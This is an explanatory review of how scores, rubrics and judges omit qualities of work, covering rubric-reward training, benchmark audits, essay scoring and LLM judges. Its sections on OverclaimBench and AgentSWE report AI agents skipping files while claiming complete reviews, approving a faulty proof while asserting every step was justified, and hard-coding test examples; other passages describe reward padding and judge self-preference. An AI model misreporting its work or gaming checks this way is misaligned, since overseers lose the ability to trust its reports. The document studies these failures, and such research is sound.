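About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% covered errors and other faults. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers had more chances to satisfy a criterion, but they also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues treat this explanation as correlational, and they trained only once per configuration. Using a less accurate judge during training roughly doubled the fall in overall quality. A more accurate judge therefore helps, but it does not fill gaps in the rubric.

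The losses were smaller on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics give more weight to faults. However, the model had never trained on those rubrics, so the comparison does not show that training on more balanced rubrics would have prevented the losses. Even when the panel judged without the rubric, its instructions named the first five qualities in the table. A quality missing from both the rubric and the instructions could have declined without anyone recording it.

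*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal and traces part of it to how the reward combines criteria, usually by adding up points for each one. After training on such a reward, the small model Qwen3-4B covered more of the rubrics' criteria for medical answers but did much worse on physician-written criteria not used in training. Those criteria measure whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

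Edits to the untrained model's answers show why such training goes wrong. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Because the reward adds up points, easily added material can make up for a missing decision. In medicine it can't, so in terms of the effort example, the value of an answer is closer to a product than a sum.

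The researchers then either kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the scores were combined into a reward, or kept the reward as a sum and halved the length limit.

| Reward used in training | Rubric coverage | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
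| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single overall mark recovered slightly more. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing, which suggests that length was mostly a symptom rather than a cause. A model judge, not clinicians, scored both measures.

The same experiments included a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is similar to a weaker incentive. The penalty restored performance on the physicians' criteria, but only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning, so the gain in coverage disappeared too. A weak incentive may be the right choice when the score omits an essential quality, but, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, it also produces less of what the score measures.

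A quality can also decline when the rubric includes it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained the same small model on rubrics for general chat. The total score kept rising while the score on the low-weight conciseness criteria steadily fell. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of chat answers, the model rose from 61.75 to a peak of 70.79, then averaged 67.41 over the last third of training. This resembles an agent that starts at a = 1 and goes past the even split, though the model still finished better than it began.

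Giving each broad dimension of the rubric equal weight raised the late average to 72.46. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out random criteria during training so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. The best version of this method averaged 69.54 in tests by Xia and colleagues. Neither method can reward a quality that the rubric omits. To address this, Xia and colleagues took the scores of a model that predicts which answers people prefer, removed the part that the rubric already explained, and added the remainder to the reward. This can reward an unlisted quality, provided the preference model's scores reflect it.

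### Cases where omitted qualities improve

The reversal in medical answers did not occur in every subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The paper leaves the reason open but suggests that the models may work new material into a piece of writing instead of appending it. If so, the material that earned points also improved the whole piece. Merely naming an item also earned nothing detectable in writing, but this cannot be the full explanation, because it earned nothing detectable in science either, where appropriateness fell.

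Training on examples instead of a score was a more useful exception. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the example answers from the same rubric collection, its HealthBench score rose from 26.1 to 35.1 and its result on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3. This is probably because good examples have qualities that nobody wrote down, and a model that imitates the examples picks up some of those qualities. This too had a drawback, as the model's score on a medical exam benchmark fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

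Selecting among finished attempts can also improve a quality that the score omits. Suppose the scored quality a and the omitted quality b vary across a model's attempts at one task, both following a normal distribution, with correlation ρ. Picking the attempt with the highest a changes the expected b by ρ times the expected gain in a, measured in standard deviations. The best of eight attempts is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean on a, so b rises by an average of 0.71 standard deviations if ρ = 0.5 and falls by the same amount if ρ = −0.5. Training can lead a model to produce attempts it would not originally have made, and the correlation may not hold for those.

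Researchers seldom check how improving one quality of code affects the others. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Kadam then compared ten techniques on four models, allowing each technique the same number of model calls. One technique generated several programs and chose among them using a ranking based partly on a static analyser, which looks for faults in code without running it. On measures that the ranking did not use, such as complexity and security tests, this technique matched or beat each of prompting for quality, planning, self-revision, a reviewer agent and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

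When the model revised its code in response to the analyser's warnings, the revised code had fewer warnings than the selected code but was no better on any other measure, and a model judge rated it lower for all four models. Selection may do less harm to other qualities because it picks a program the model would have written anyway, whereas a revision can remove a warning in a way that makes the code worse. But these comparisons were with other techniques at equal cost, so they do not show that selection leaves every quality as good as in a single attempt. For the two Gemma models, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of attempts to choose from grew.

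## Audits of metrics and their agreement with human grades

Before anyone optimises for a metric, two common checks might reveal that it omits a dimension of quality. An auditor can compare the metric's contents with a description of what it should measure, or a researcher can compare its scores with human grades for the same work.

### Content audits of benchmarks and agent evaluations

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) audited 445 benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts removed the papers that did not meet the criteria and answered a fixed list of questions about each remaining paper.

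The questions cover, in order, the phenomenon the benchmark should measure, the task that represents it, how the metric scores the answers, and what the paper concludes. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
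| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Treats the phenomenon as having several parts | 61.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Marks at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Marks answers only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Uses a model judge for at least some answers | 17.1% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Reports statistical tests or uncertainty | 16.0% |
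| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Many of the benchmarks are openly narrow. The experts found that 253 set out to cover only part of the phenomenon as their own papers defined it, and 196 set out to cover all of it. They judged the papers' claims consistent with the definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18. The risk therefore lies less in the papers' claims than in readers seeing a score for "reasoning" or "coding" without reading the definition.

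Few papers checked their scores against practice. The review reports that 31.2% of benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but most of these were benchmarks the experts considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 papers, about 5%, actually compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

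Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, six of which address one of Messick's two threats. To reduce construct underrepresentation, they ask authors to define the phenomenon and state which aspects they exclude, to sample tasks that represent it, and to justify the link between the task and the claim. To reduce irrelevant variance, they ask authors to control for unrelated skills such as following a strict answer format, to prepare for models that have seen the questions in training, and to study the errors models make. The other two concern the limits of reused datasets and the use of statistics.

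Studying errors is much less useful for finding what a metric omits, because code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain is never counted as an error.

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller audit that focused on agents. It screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025, kept 84, and recorded whether each of the 84 measured anything in four categories.

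| Category | Examples | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | robustness, compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred | trust, usability, fit with people's workflow | 30% |
| Economic | cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centred measures, compared with about 25% expected if the two were unrelated (0.83 × 0.30). Roughly 70 papers measured technical performance, 25 measured human-centred qualities and 13 measured both, so nearly half of the human-centred papers had no technical measure. Two groups of researchers seem to divide the work and seldom test the same agent for both. The paper also reports technical shares of 96% for academic work and 87% for industry work, which are hard to reconcile with the overall share of 83% because both are higher.

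Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that these gaps explain why agents with good benchmark results disappoint in use. Their case studies support this only weakly, because the researchers chose cases that had gone wrong. Some of the failures also look technical. For example, McDonald's shut down an automated drive-through system that had repeatedly misunderstood customers and once added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. A better accuracy test might have caught these errors without any measure of trust or usability.

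Both audits could find only the gaps that their lists of questions or categories covered. Bean and colleagues drew their questions from earlier writing on validity. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues settled on four categories after a trial with 25 papers, and none of the four obviously covers code maintainability. They recorded only whether a category was present, so a paper that counts passed tests and one that measures a dozen technical qualities receive the same mark. They also found that just 5% of papers followed an agent over time, which they could report only because they had chosen to count it.

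### Automated essay scoring

Comparing metrics with human grades seems to avoid this problem, because a grader can respond to a quality that nobody has listed. Automated essay scoring has the longest record of such comparisons. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, trace it to 1966, when Ellis Page reported that a computer's grades were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Page later used *trins* for the intrinsic qualities of an essay, such as fluency and diction, and *proxes* for the approximations that a program can count. Developers typically took a few hundred human-graded essays, looked for the proxes that best predicted the grades, and combined them into a score.

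Attali and Burstein worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), whose e-rater program had scored essays since 1999. Their version of e-rater used about ten features. It counted grammar and usage errors relative to essay length. It measured organisation by comparing the essay with a standard five-paragraph plan, and development by the average length of the essay's parts. It measured vocabulary by word length and rarity, and compared the essay's words with those in essays that had already been graded. No feature measured whether a statement was true or whether a conclusion followed from the argument.

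E-rater's scores still matched human grades closely. Nearly 2,000 pupils had each written two essays, so Attali and Burstein could estimate the reliability of each kind of score. E-rater's scores for a pupil's two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average of two human grades at 0.58. To correct for this unreliability, they divided the correlation between e-rater and human scores by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The corrected correlation was 0.97, which implies an uncorrected one of about 0.57. They concluded that e-rater measured virtually the same construct as the human graders.

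The same paper gives a good reason to doubt that conclusion. Attali and Burstein note that a program that measures only an essay's length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other, and they add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a persistent critic of these systems, reports in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that length accounts for 40–60% of the variation in grades when students have 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they have an hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. Word count predicts grades well only when students write in a hurry about something they have not prepared.

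Education Week (2012) reported on a larger comparison, in which nine systems graded essays from a pool of 22,000 supplied by six states and largely matched the human scores. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the study never defined writing ability. Four of its eight sets of essays were short answers that graders had marked for content alone. For one set, students had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there, and graders had a list of acceptable points.

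The study also held people and programs to different standards. It compared each human grader with the other, but compared the programs with a final grade, which in those four sets was the higher of the two human grades. If one person gave a 3 and the other a 4, the study counted this as a human disagreement, but counted a program that had learned to round up to 4 as exactly right. Perelman's objection removes much of the support for the claim that the programs equalled people, though it doesn't show that the programs graded badly.

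E-rater agreed with human readers much less often on essays written to fool it. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), specialists in writing, linguistics and computing wrote essays that they expected the program to grade too high or too low. The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, summarises the results in its 2013 position statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of these essays, but e-rater came within one point of the readers on only 65%. Some essays earned the top mark from e-rater by repeating whole paragraphs. Others lost marks for subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

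Later versions of e-rater flagged some of these tricks but missed other kinds of nonsense. Perelman's BABEL generator takes a few keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless prose full of long, rare words, such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 of these essays and ran them through e-rater. The 2014 version flagged none and gave most of them a 4 or 5, far higher than a human reader would. A 2016 version with extra features, including one for coherence, gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still much too high.

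Cahill and colleagues, who also worked on e-rater, then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error in a test on 41,260 essays. The features already captured the difference, but the scoring formula didn't count it as a flaw and gave unlimited credit for rare words. Adding a flag for the flaw was easy once someone had supplied examples. The flag caught fewer than 100 of 434,656 real student essays, and people had marked nearly all of those it caught as very poor or unscorable.

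However, the classifier mostly recognises BABEL's peculiar vocabulary, so it would probably miss a false or illogical essay written in ordinary words. Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between the words of an essay. This measure separated nonsense from genuine essays fairly well in four of the five writing tasks, but the two overlapped considerably in the fifth, where students summarised two sources. Even a reliable measure of this kind would show only that an essay's words are related in meaning, so a fluent but false essay could pass.

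### Why close agreement proves little

A short calculation shows how a metric can omit half of what matters and still track human grades. Suppose, as in the worked example earlier, that quality is Q = q₁ + q₂, and that the metric S records q₁ perfectly and q₂ not at all. Let both qualities have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between them. Then

Cov(S, Q) = Var(q₁) + Cov(q₁, q₂) = σ²(1 + r)

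Var(Q) = σ² + σ² + 2rσ² = 2σ²(1 + r)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

Corr(S, Q) = σ²(1 + r) / [σ · σ√(2(1 + r))] = √((1 + r)/2)

| Correlation r between q₁ and q₂ | Correlation of the metric with quality |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |

The metric is the same in every row, so its agreement with quality falls from 0.95 to 0.50 only because the work changes. An agreement study therefore shows how well a metric tracks quality in a particular collection of work. If correct code in that collection also tends to be maintainable, a test of correctness will appear to measure both well. That result may not hold for code from an agent that has learned to pass tests, because optimising for q₁ can weaken or reverse its correlation with q₂.

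Even a correlation of 0.95 allows large errors about individual pieces of work. At r = 0.8, assuming normal distributions, two pieces with the same score still typically differ in q₂ by about 0.85 of a standard deviation. That may be acceptable to someone comparing the average quality of two models' code, but it is less acceptable to a maintainer deciding whether to merge one change.

By the same formula, a metric that measured only one of two equally important sides of writing would reach e-rater's 0.97 if the two sides had a correlation of 0.88. A correlation that high may be plausible for pupils in grades 6 to 12, since those who spell and organise well probably tend to argue better too. The 0.97 is evidence that e-rater ranks ordinary pupils much as teachers do, but it can't show whether e-rater measures argument.

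Developers often say that a metric agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This standard is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose each human grade equals Q plus an independent random error, and the grades of two people correlate at ρ. A metric that records q₁ without error then has a correlation with either person's grades of

√ρ × √((1 + r)/2)

With ρ = 0.7 and r = 0.8 this comes to 0.79, so a metric that ignores half of quality agrees with each person better than the two people agree with each other. With r = 0.5 it is still 0.72, because the program's consistency raises agreement more than its incompleteness lowers it. In nearly all the sets of essays that Attali and Burstein tested, e-rater agreed with a human grader at least as well as a second human grader did. This calculation would lead us to expect that result whether or not e-rater was missing something.

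Poor agreement can be more informative than good agreement. With r = 0 and the same human graders, the correlation would be 0.59, and an investigator looking into the shortfall might find a quality that nobody had listed. But a complete metric would also score 0.59 if the human grades were so erratic that ρ was 0.35. Telling these cases apart requires at least two independent human grades for each piece of work. An audit can detect the missing quality only if that quality varies separately from q₁ in the sample and the graders take it into account.

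### When human graders share the omission

Human graders sometimes ignore the same quality that a metric omits. NCTE claims that computers seem to score as well as people because testing companies train people to score like computers, for instance by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate. If so, even perfect agreement between human and computer scores would be no evidence about accuracy. ETS (2013) acknowledged that researchers knew little about how graders think, and that this could undermine confidence in programs built to imitate their grades.

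Model judges raise the same problem. In search engine evaluation, a judge decides whether a document is relevant to a query. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "gold" for assessments by someone who knows the topic and really needed the information. Hired graders and models are third parties whose assessments only estimate that person's judgment. Agreement between two third parties supports the validity of one only if there is separate evidence that the other is valid. By the same reasoning, a disagreement between a model judge and hired graders does not show that the model is wrong.

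In the early years of a web-search competition run by TREC, a long-standing series of shared evaluations, careful human grading led several teams to conclude that information about links between pages was no help or even did harm. Links are extremely useful for searching the web. Thomas and colleagues explain that the competition's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent how people use the web. A model judge that agreed perfectly with the human graders would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

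Agreement means even less when the system and its judge share a method. Clarke and Dietz knew that the organisers of TREC 2024 were using UMBRELA, a judge based on a language model, and submitted a system that ordered its results by UMBRELA's output. It rated well. A similar problem arises when an agent revises its work until a copy of itself approves, and the same model then judges the result.

Thomas and colleagues accept that model judges can agree with human assessors and cost far less. But in their experience, these judges detect spam well and seem poor at assessing medical text. An overall agreement rate across many subjects could hide this difference, so a user would need to know how the judge compares with experts on the kind of work being graded.

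### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists have long looked for more than agreement when validating a measure. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and examining all the correlations together. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies their two main ideas to AI. *Convergent* evidence shows that a measure correlates with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant* evidence shows that it can tell apart constructs that should be distinct. For example, a mathematics benchmark has convergent evidence if it correlates with other mathematics benchmarks. If it correlates just as strongly with a reading test, much of the variation in its scores may come from how well models read the questions.

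E-rater's 0.97 correlation with human scores is only convergent evidence, because the comparison used two methods, human and machine scoring, but covered a single trait, writing ability. An older study that Attali and Burstein mention shows how little such evidence can establish. It found a correlation of 0.90, corrected for unreliability, between essays by 234 students and a multiple-choice test of English, even though the test didn't require them to compose anything.

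Discriminant evidence is especially useful for finding a criterion that a judge scores but does not measure. Suppose a model judge gives separate marks for correctness and maintainability but cannot assess maintainability, so it bases both marks on correctness. Experts rate the same code accurately on both qualities, which correlate at 0.8 across this code.

| | Experts' correctness rating | Experts' maintainability rating |
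|---|---|---|
| Judge's correctness mark | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Judge's maintainability mark | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the judge's maintainability ratings correlate more strongly with the experts' correctness ratings than with their maintainability ratings. The opposite would be true of a judge that could assess both qualities. This problem would not be apparent from the 0.80 correlation between the two sets of maintainability ratings alone. The check works even though the judge can't assess maintainability, but the experts must already have rated maintainability separately.

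Comparisons with evidence from outside the test can also reveal differences between measures that otherwise agree. Attali and Burstein cite a 2002 study that compared essay scores with other signs of writing ability, which according to NCTE included grades in courses with a lot of writing. Scores from an earlier version of e-rater correlated somewhat less strongly with these indicators than human scores did. The human correlations were also low, so the indicators are a crude standard, but they still distinguished the two kinds of score.

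### Factor models of benchmark scores

With results for many models on many benchmarks, researchers can look for a few underlying abilities that explain most of the pattern. Bean and colleagues mention this method, factor analysis, as a way to estimate abilities with less interference from incidental skills. In its simplest form, a model's score on benchmark j is

Xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

where f is the shared ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including random error. If the eⱼ are independent, the covariance between benchmarks j and k is λⱼλₖVar(f), so the observed correlations allow an analyst to estimate the λs.

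Such a model can show that five benchmarks with different names mostly measure one thing, or that a supposedly single ability has two parts. It can also mislead, because benchmark scores may rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the abilities being studied. At least 40% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues use some multiple-choice questions, and skill with that format could appear as a factor of its own. Separate abilities can also merge into one factor if, for example, every AI model in the sample that writes more correct code also writes more maintainable code.

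A factor model, like the variance of a single score, cannot reveal a quality that no benchmark in the set measures. A hundred more tests of correctness would only make the estimate of correctness more precise. If correctness and maintainability are correlated, the factor will predict maintainability to some extent, but it cannot identify the models whose code is more or less maintainable than its correctness would suggest.

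Adding one benchmark that measures the missing quality may not be enough to reveal it. Suppose the older benchmarks measure only correctness (q₁), and a new benchmark's score is q₁ + q₂, where q₂ is maintainability and the two qualities are uncorrelated with equal variance. The factor model explains half of the new benchmark's variance and assigns the other half to eⱼ. The only benchmark that measures maintainability then looks like a poor measure of correctness, and may seem the best one to drop. Running it again on fresh tasks would show that the unexplained half is stable and therefore not random error. A second benchmark that depends on maintainability would help more, because correctness could not fully explain the correlation between the two.

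## Experiments in which the missing part is known in advance

A metric and human graders may agree because both ignore the same quality. An experimenter can avoid this problem by listing beforehand what complete work would contain, such as every word hidden in a puzzle or every defect in a set of files. Comparing the finished work with the list shows what the worker missed, and comparing the worker's own account with the list shows whether the worker noticed the omissions.

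The missing part may be a set of cases, such as ten files that a reviewer skipped when checking code for security, or a dimension, such as maintainability, which a reviewer may never consider even after opening every file. Spot checks work well against missing cases. If an agent skipped one file in ten, a supervisor who picks 22 files at random has about a 90% chance of including a skipped one. But a supervisor who also overlooks maintainability won't learn anything about it, even by rechecking every file for security.

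### People who learned what they had missed

People who do badly at a task tend to rate their performance only slightly lower than people who do well rate theirs. In 2005 the psychologists Deanna Caputo and David Dunning proposed that this happens because people don't know about the solutions they failed to find, and so can't take them into account. Jarrett (2005) summarises their work in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*.

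Caputo and Dunning gave hundreds of students tasks that included playing the word game Boggle, looking for an artist's name hidden in his pictures, and finding grammatical errors in a passage. The students rated their own performance based on what they had found. After the researchers told them everything they had missed, the students rated themselves again, far more accurately.

In Boggle, players look for words in a grid of letters. A player who finds 20 words doesn't know whether the grid contains 40 words or 200. Some improvement in accuracy was almost inevitable when the students rated themselves again after seeing the answers, because they could then work out their scores. The improvement still suggests that vanity alone didn't inflate the first ratings, since the students could have kept overrating themselves even with the answers in front of them.

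In Boggle and in the pictures, the students missed individual cases. They knew what a word was, and could presumably recognise the artist's name once someone pointed to it. In proofreading, though, a student may overlook an error while knowing the rule it breaks, or may not know the rule and so miss every error of that kind. A list of the missed errors makes up for both failures, so the improved ratings could reflect either one.

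Caputo and Dunning expected the problem to be worse in tasks such as designing a building or writing a song, where nobody can list all the possible solutions. Much of agents' work is similarly open-ended, but for some tasks a complete list of solutions exists.

### OverclaimBench

An agent reviewing a folder has a list of the files it should read, and its tool records show which ones it has opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents tell the user when they have left files out. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan based on a software team's backlog.

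Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. All eight proprietary models had context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) large enough to hold all the files in each scenario, so lack of space does not explain why those models skipped some files.

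The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of runs still left at least one file untouched. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

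The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each scenario. One was a backup job that reported success while failing, and another was a payments function that checked the user's permission for only the first account in a batch. A model judge compared each final report with the list of planted defects.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
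| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, although their admission did warn the user that the work was unfinished. Their rate was higher partly because admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where the defects were harder to find. The 1.8 figure also mixes easy and hard scenarios, so it does not isolate the effect of skipping files.

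A second experiment gives better evidence on that point. Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to delegate much of the review to subagents (agents that the main agent starts and directs) or to do everything themselves. Requiring delegation raised the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The agents were no more open about the gaps that remained. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

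The skipped files are missing cases, and the agent's own context usually contained the evidence of them. The limit on honest self-report concerns differences that an agent cannot perceive, so it does not apply here. Delegation is a partial exception, since the main agent may see only a subagent's summary. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. With or without delegation, a short program could detect the skipped files by comparing the list of files with the tool records, without judging the quality of the review.

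The reason agents leave such gaps out of their reports is less certain. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader who sees only the final report during training may rate a claim of completeness above an honest admission, but they did not test this. OpenAI had earlier reported reducing false claims by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, produced misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. These rates come from deliberately demanding scenarios, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the same behaviour.

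Agents reported 83.2% of defects when every relevant line had appeared in their context, and 1.8% otherwise. When they had the evidence but did not report the defect, they seem not to have noticed it. In a follow-up, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked the model to sign off on it. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any.

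Smyth and colleagues' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page. If they are right, the model treated the faulty proof and the correct one alike in those runs, as in Mahran's partition model. Even so, the model had not missed a dimension, since it treated validity as a requirement for proofs and reported checking this one for it.

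### AgentSWE

Example cases can leave out part of what a user wants even when the user has written it all down. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build other agents. For each of ten "Creation" tasks, the builder started with an empty workspace, a written requirement and two example cases. It could submit versions and see their scores on the examples. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six unseen cases, some of which tested parts of the requirement that the examples did not cover.

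The 50 Creation runs averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases. The eleven runs that scored at least 90 on the examples at the end of development averaged only 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of the eleven, the builder had written the two examples directly into the code.

Omitted requirements account for only part of this fall. The unseen cases also had new inputs, and many of the delivered agents broke. Across the Creation runs, 58.1% of the traced executions failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent crashed or ran out of time. An agent that crashes on a new document fails at something the examples did test, so the failure comes from missing cases rather than an omitted requirement.

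Five "Optimization" tasks come closer to isolating the effect of missing cases. In each, the builder started with a working agent and tried to raise its score on an existing benchmark. The examples and the unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the examples but only 1.8 on the unseen cases. The examples omitted no requirement, so the builders had mostly fitted their agents to particular cases. Some of the difference may be luck, because the procedure kept whichever version scored highest on the examples.

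The tasks in which builders added features to existing software include a clearer example of an omitted requirement. One delivered version of OpenWiki passed every basic check and reported that its run was complete, but it left four of the five required categories of output empty in every unseen case. In eight of ten runs on these tasks by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, feedback on the examples named a requirement that the work violated, and the final version still violated it on unseen cases. This is an underweighted quality, because the builder knew about the requirement but did not act on it adequately.

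Since the requirement was available in writing, a builder could have derived its own tests from it. Wang and colleagues told builders to write additional cases and run their agents from start to finish. On unseen cases, the average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and from 29.6 to 31.2 for one that turns documents into slides. With only three builds per condition, neither gain was clearly larger than the variation between builds.

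More examples did not reliably help either. In a separate comparison, builders with no examples averaged 0 on PDF translation and 4.2 on slides. Two examples raised these averages to 34.3 and 33.5, perhaps because examples show how the evaluation will start the agent and what output it requires. With four examples, the averages fell to 33.2 and 15.2.

Wang and colleagues also compared the builders' closing reports with their records. Only 6 of 42 Creation reports contradicted the records, which looks much better than the results from OverclaimBench. But this check covers only what the builder could have known. A builder that truthfully reported passing both examples would count as accurate even if its agent failed all six unseen cases.

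Having a model read the code would have given little warning of the failures that running the agents on unseen cases exposed. A model judge reviewed the source code of each Creation delivery on eight dimensions. Excluding the weakest builder, Qwen3.6, code that scored zero on the unseen cases received an average mark of 44.2 from the judge, compared with 45.8 for the rest.

### Judges that favour their own output

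The model that graded the Creation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the five builders. It finished third, which is reassuring but does not rule out *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Experiments on self-preference reverse the usual design by looking for pairs of equally good answers, so any consistent preference for the judge's own answer must come from something other than quality.

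Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of ten.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Let ρ be the share of pairs involving its own answer in which it chose that answer both times. For pairs of answers by other models, the researchers designated one answer as the target and let ρ₀ be the share in which the judge chose the target both times. The measure of self-preference is

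β = ρ − ρ₀

| Judge | Own answer chosen (ρ) | Baseline (ρ₀) | Self-preference (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the 20 judges could recognise the better answer when the difference in quality was large, and 13 did so at least 80% of the time. Of these 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Self-preference therefore varies between model judges, although Epoch AI later found newer models preferring their own output even to better human work.

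Yang and colleagues' definition of ρ₀ does not support their argument that subtracting it removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, regardless of its preferences. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one has a ρ of 1 and a ρ₀ of 0.5, so its β is 0.5 even though authorship does not affect its choices. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models as reference judges, likewise found that the style of the answers influences measured self-preference.

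Neither a preference for one's own authorship nor a preference for length is part of the quality being graded, so confusing the two may not matter much to someone who only wants a fair grade. The judge's own answers may also be better in some way that the five dimensions leave out, which would be more serious because the method would then count a real quality as bias. Yang and colleagues had three experts group answers by overall quality, and the experts' groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. This makes a large omission less likely, but smaller ones are still possible.

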